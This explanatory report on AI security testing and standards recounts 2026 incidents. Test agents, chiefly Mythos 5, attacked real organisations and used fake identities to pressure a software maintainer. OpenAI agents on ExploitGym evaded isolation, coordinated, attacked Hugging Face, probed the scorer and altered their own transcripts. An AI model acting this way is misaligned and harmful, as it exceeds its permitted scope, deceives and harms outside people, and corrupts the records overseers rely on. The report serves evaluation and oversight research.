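In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

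AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access (they had not escaped) and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most that the models could do. The agents could therefore reach real people without the safeguards of a finished product, so the results are poor evidence of how often the released products would do the same.

Some of the causes were faults in the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. The instructions also did not forbid deceiving people or using the internet for attacks. AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, though a human penetration tester would have had a written scope.

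The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The count of nine runs out of 43 therefore can't be treated as an estimate from 43 independent trials. Software testers prevent such interference by resetting everything between tests, which isn't possible on the public internet.

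AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, through general security monitoring of its network. Its report recommends watching evaluations as they run, requiring a reason for any internet access, checking that tasks can be solved the intended way, and limiting in advance what an agent could do if it went out of scope. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made the changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluations.

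Instructions can also describe the test environment incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases because its list of tests with possible internet access was incomplete. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Testers who rely on isolation have to check the network itself, because a prompt cannot enforce isolation.

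### What a model answers and what it does

During the incident, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether it attacked because it believed this. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, written just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating its tools' replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

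This is a metamorphic test, because more evidence of harm should make an attack less likely. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that forbade the attack outright, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. Even so, benchmarking a model's answers about what would be acceptable is a poor substitute for testing how it acts.

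Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Each run was a single attempt of up to 200 turns. Nobody was attacking the agent, so these rates are not comparable with attack success rates for prompt injection.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not doing so |
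|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

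The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, and it often attacked in the replay of the incident, where Mythos 5 had already done the preparation. An agent that starts from nothing may pass a test only because it never gets far enough to misbehave. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs still had turns left when they reached the limit on how much text the model can handle.

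Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs were three repetitions of the same 100 scenarios, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate lies somewhere between about 1%, the limit for 300 independent runs, and 3%. This limit applies only to simulated exercises like these.

### When the model recognises the test

A test can give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested. If the model concludes that nothing around it is real, it may do things it would not do to real people, which would make the test overestimate the danger. The test can also underestimate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual when it concludes that its conduct is being graded.

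Both problems affected the eight-model comparison. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this in 24% of its runs, and each of the other models did so in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% might therefore be lower in a real exercise, although the attacks were still outside the scope of its instructions.

Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model follows its instructions and avoids harm. Later Anthropic models mentioned this far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't determine how much of the drop in the attack rate, from 60% to almost zero, comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test. A developer who compared only the attack rates would attribute the whole drop to better alignment.

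It would be a mistake to address the first problem by discarding every run in which the model writes that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 also wrote that real people were simulated. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for being in a simulation. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. In 12%, it wrote that a clock showing 2026 must be part of a simulation, although 2026 was the correct year.

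OpenAI has also reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings simulated. That seems right for Mythos 5, which had bad reasons for calling them simulated. It is less clearly right for GPT-6 Astra, which was usually correct, so the researchers left that model out of their main analysis of the replay. A report can at least give the recognition rate next to the attack rate.

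False justifications also make monitoring harder. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that checks where an agent connects and what it sends doesn't depend on that reasoning.

### Agents that worked on the test itself

Other agents, at OpenAI, tried to change how the test would score them. In July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to capture a flag by exploiting a given software flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than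 a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the intended route, which ExploitGym's developers had not realised. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had a general way to produce the right flags. They did not simply submit them, because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the benchmark would have counted the flags as successes on tasks that could not be solved as intended.

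Impossible tasks are therefore useful as a control, since any success on one means the scoring is faulty or the agent cheated. They are also risky, because AISI's report lists near-impossible tasks as a likely reason agents look for forbidden routes. A tester who deliberately includes one therefore needs strong containment. For the remaining tasks, a reference solution would show that the intended route exists. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, so testers may have to drop some tasks.

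The agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained successful alterations, all small. Testers use transcripts to score runs, monitor agents and work out what went wrong, so transcripts have to be recorded somewhere the agent can't reach. Results for individual agents were not independent here either, because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others.

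METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 transcripts, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the main model was an internal research prototype, not intended for release. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the agents that customers use, but much better evidence about the conditions in which developers test new models, because they run unreleased prototypes there.

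Stronger isolation would have made both incidents less likely, but it can also make a test easier to recognise. AISI's simulated exercises couldn't harm anyone because another model invented every reply, but GPT-6 Astra usually detected the simulation. Real software on a closed network would be more convincing, although an agent might still recognise the test because services it expected were missing.

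## Standards for the security testing of AI

The AI Security Institute rewrote its rules for running evaluations after its test agents had acted against real people. A standard sets such rules for many organisations. Buyers can write it into contracts, auditors can check a company against it, and regulators may accept compliance with it as evidence that the company has obeyed the law. Several standards on testing AI have appeared since 2024, and two borrow heavily from software testing.

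### A software tester's guide to attacks

The earliest of these standards documents is ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024), a 32-page technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute that offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. ETSI organized it around software testing concepts, with one part each on producing test inputs, adequacy criteria and oracles. It covers only individual learned components, although ETSI notes that the rest of the system also needs testing. The guidance could therefore help someone test the classifier inside a malware detector, but not an agent with tools.

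Most of the first part is a catalogue of 20 ways to make adversarial examples, all of which alter the inputs to a trained model. Twelve need full knowledge of the model and eight need none. The introduction recommends extending security tests to the training data, but the catalogue contains no poisoning attacks. It also omits jailbreaks and prompt injection. The document's age probably explains some of these omissions, since none of the dated works in its reference list is later than 2021.

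ETSI also uses the term "mutation testing" in an unusual way, to describe fuzzing and metamorphic testing, which change the input instead of planting faults in the program. Someone who followed ETSI's headings could report having done mutation testing without checking whether the attacks can find a known weakness.

The part on oracles is sounder. It recommends differential testing and metamorphic relations, and warns that undiscovered errors in the reference system can cause false alarms and missed faults.

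### What ETSI recommends on neuron coverage

The report defines neuron coverage and several related measures, including k-multisection coverage and surprise adequacy. Citing a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues, ETSI warns that such measures are not enough to make a network more robust and that testers should not rely on them alone.

Later studies support this warning and justify a stronger one, because coverage measures the variety of a set of tests better than it indicates whether a model is robust. ETSI's wording still allows a tester to count high coverage as one of several signs of security.

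The formula that ETSI attributes to Pei and colleagues is also a problem, because it counts a neuron only if *every* test input activates it, whereas the usual measure requires just one. In the earlier example with four neurons and three inputs, only neuron 1 was active every time, so coverage would be 25% instead of 50%. Adding a test can never raise coverage under this formula, so a tester would get the best score by running a single input.

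ETSI suggests setting a robustness target before testing begins and using it to decide when to stop. This is better than a coverage target, but robustness is hard to measure. One proposed measure is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, though ETSI acknowledges that computing it may be infeasible. Another measure is the largest perturbation budget within which the model's answer stays the same. For networks too large to verify, the tester has to estimate this budget with attacks, so the reliability of the stopping rule depends on how strong the attacks are.

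On the quality of attacks, the guidance is weak:

- ETSI calls building a database of adversarial examples "justifiable", because examples made for one model often fool another. But a defence can catch nearly all such examples and still miss every one made for it, as Carlini and Wagner found.
- According to ETSI, one well-known attack always finds an adversarial example because it has no perturbation budget. In practice, attacks without a budget can fail, and Pintor and colleagues treat such failures as a sign of a bad evaluation.
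- The reference list includes Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist for evaluations, but ETSI uses it only to support a remark that one attack is hard to tune.

The report does contain one useful check, a note that testers must ensure the system was not designed to recognise the test inputs.

### Letting risk decide what to test

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Overview of testing AI systems* in November 2025 as part 2 of the 42119 series. It explains how to apply their existing software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Organisations that follow the new document must use the test processes and documentation rules in 29119.

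Risk determines which tests to run. The organisation lists what could go wrong, estimates how bad and how likely each outcome is, combines the two estimates, and starts with the highest. Suppose the antivirus company from the earlier example scores both on a scale of 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransomware author alters files to evade the detector | 5 | 4 | 20 |
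| Retraining makes the detector miss old malware | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| A saboteur poisons the shared samples | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The company would test for evasion first. It might not test for poisoning at all, because ISO/IEC allows an organisation to accept a risk or transfer it to somebody else instead of testing for it.

The 1 in the last row is the weak point. ISO/IEC suggests basing likelihood on factors such as the quality of the requirements, the skills of the staff, the complexity of the system and historical information. These factors suit accidents better than attacks. A company that has never noticed a poisoning attack has little history to use, and the likelihood of one depends on what an attacker would gain. The numbers are more useful if the company writes an attacker model before filling in the table.

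The document also adds two levels of testing between unit tests and integration tests. Testers first examine the data used to produce the model, then the model itself. Unit tests in this scheme mostly cover the code beneath the model. ISO/IEC calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use. Repeating them would reveal drift in the model's behaviour, but not a new kind of attack.

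A company would choose its tests based on the risks, so it would run an adaptive attack only if it judged one necessary in its own risk assessment.

Other parts of the series should give more detail. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and was still a draft in August 2026. Part 7, *Red teaming*, will give guidance on planning, running and reporting red-team exercises on any type of AI system. ISO/IEC registered it as a new project in April 2025, and it was still at that stage in March 2026.

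### A duty to test, without a method

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, is a full European standard, adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any standards that conflict with it. Its provisions on testing include the following, where "operators" are the organisations that deploy a system:

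| Provision | Who | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment | Developers | Required |
| Test the system before deploying it | Operators, with developers' support | Required |
| Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Both | Required |
| Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills | Both | Recommended |
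| Share test findings with operators | Developers | Recommended |
| Check that outputs don't let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data | Developers | Recommended |
| Run a new security test after a major update | Developers | Recommended |

The third row is valuable because a company that re-runs a supplier's evaluation may discover that the published figure was wrong. But if the original attack had a bug, repeating it exactly will reproduce the error. The fourth row would help because developers have little incentive to break their own defences, but it is only a recommendation.

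These provisions do not set a number of attempts, a perturbation budget or a pass mark, so a company could comply with very little testing. ETSI refers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on checking compliance. The standard also requires developers and operators to make sure that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. Read literally, this requirement is very demanding for a language model, and ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they have.

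IEC 62443-4-1, an older standard for industrial control systems, is more specific. According to slides from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, it calls for testing whether the protections work against the threats in the developer's threat model. Testers try each layer of defence if there are several. Penetration testers then approach the product as an attacker would, often combining weaknesses. Testing a protection against the threat it is meant to stop is close to an adaptive attack, and EN 304 223 has no equivalent provision.

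### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act bears directly on security testing. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers have to address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, but the article doesn't prescribe a test.

The other duty, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Future Conformity Assessments for AI Safety and Security*, a presentation by the testing company DEKRA, summarises it as a duty to evaluate the model by standardised protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. Under Article 55, these protocols and tools should also reflect the state of the art. The article does not mention adaptive attacks,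 but a regulator could reasonably argue that the state of the art includes them, given the results against twelve language-model defences.

The two duties start at very different times. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
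| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, including Article 15 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU postponed the last two dates in 2026, partly because the standards were late. A company that follows a *harmonised* standard, one written for the Act and published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development then, so a company that follows EN 304 223 gets no such presumption.

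The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Developers have had a legal duty to use standardised protocols since August 2025, but no harmonised standard provides them. The Commission points developers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, but following the code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

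The European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes the Commission's first known response to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left their test environments and attacked other organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

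The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were disputing the Act's reach. If the exemption applies, the Act may not cover some of the riskiest testing, which developers do on unreleased models. The cases may also not settle what counts as adequate adversarial testing, because the Commission's questions concern the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU.

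### Should regulators fix the test?

The case for a fixed test is familiar from other kinds of product certification. ND iTC, a technical community that writes test documents for network devices under the Common Criteria certification scheme, argues that fixed evaluation activities give "comparable, transparent and repeatable results" and help developers prepare.

Preparing for a known test is harmless when the product is a router. If the test checks that the router rejects an expired certificate, a developer prepares by making it do so, which is what the buyer wants. But a developer who prepares for a known list of adversarial examples may only teach the model to recognise that list. MetaSecAlign did well on a fixed set of prompt injections and then failed against adaptive attacks. Its developers faced no regulator, and a test that decides whether a company may sell its product or must pay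 a fine would create a much stronger incentive to fit the defence to the test.

This objection applies most strongly to stored inputs. A standard can instead specify an attack program that searches for new inputs on each model, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers. Even a fixed procedure can expose many exaggerated claims, and it gives regulators a minimum to apply equally to every company. Developers can still design around it, deliberately or not. For example, the k-winners-take-all defence looked much stronger against AutoAttack than against an attack designed for that defence.

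I think a regulator needs both a fixed program of tests as the minimum and an adaptive attack by independent testers before anyone relies on a defence. The results of adaptive attacks will be harder to compare between companies. A standard could reduce that problem by fixing the attacker model, the time allowed and what the testers must report, while letting them choose the attacks. IEC 62443-4-1, for example, calls for an attacker's approach without listing the attacks.

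None of the provisions described here explicitly requires an adaptive attack. They also don't require testers to show that their attacks work, although that requirement would be easier to standardise. Checks such as doubling the number of search steps, or running an agent benchmark with the attacks removed, don't depend on a secret list of test inputs, so publishing them in a standard would do little to help developers tailor a defence to the test.
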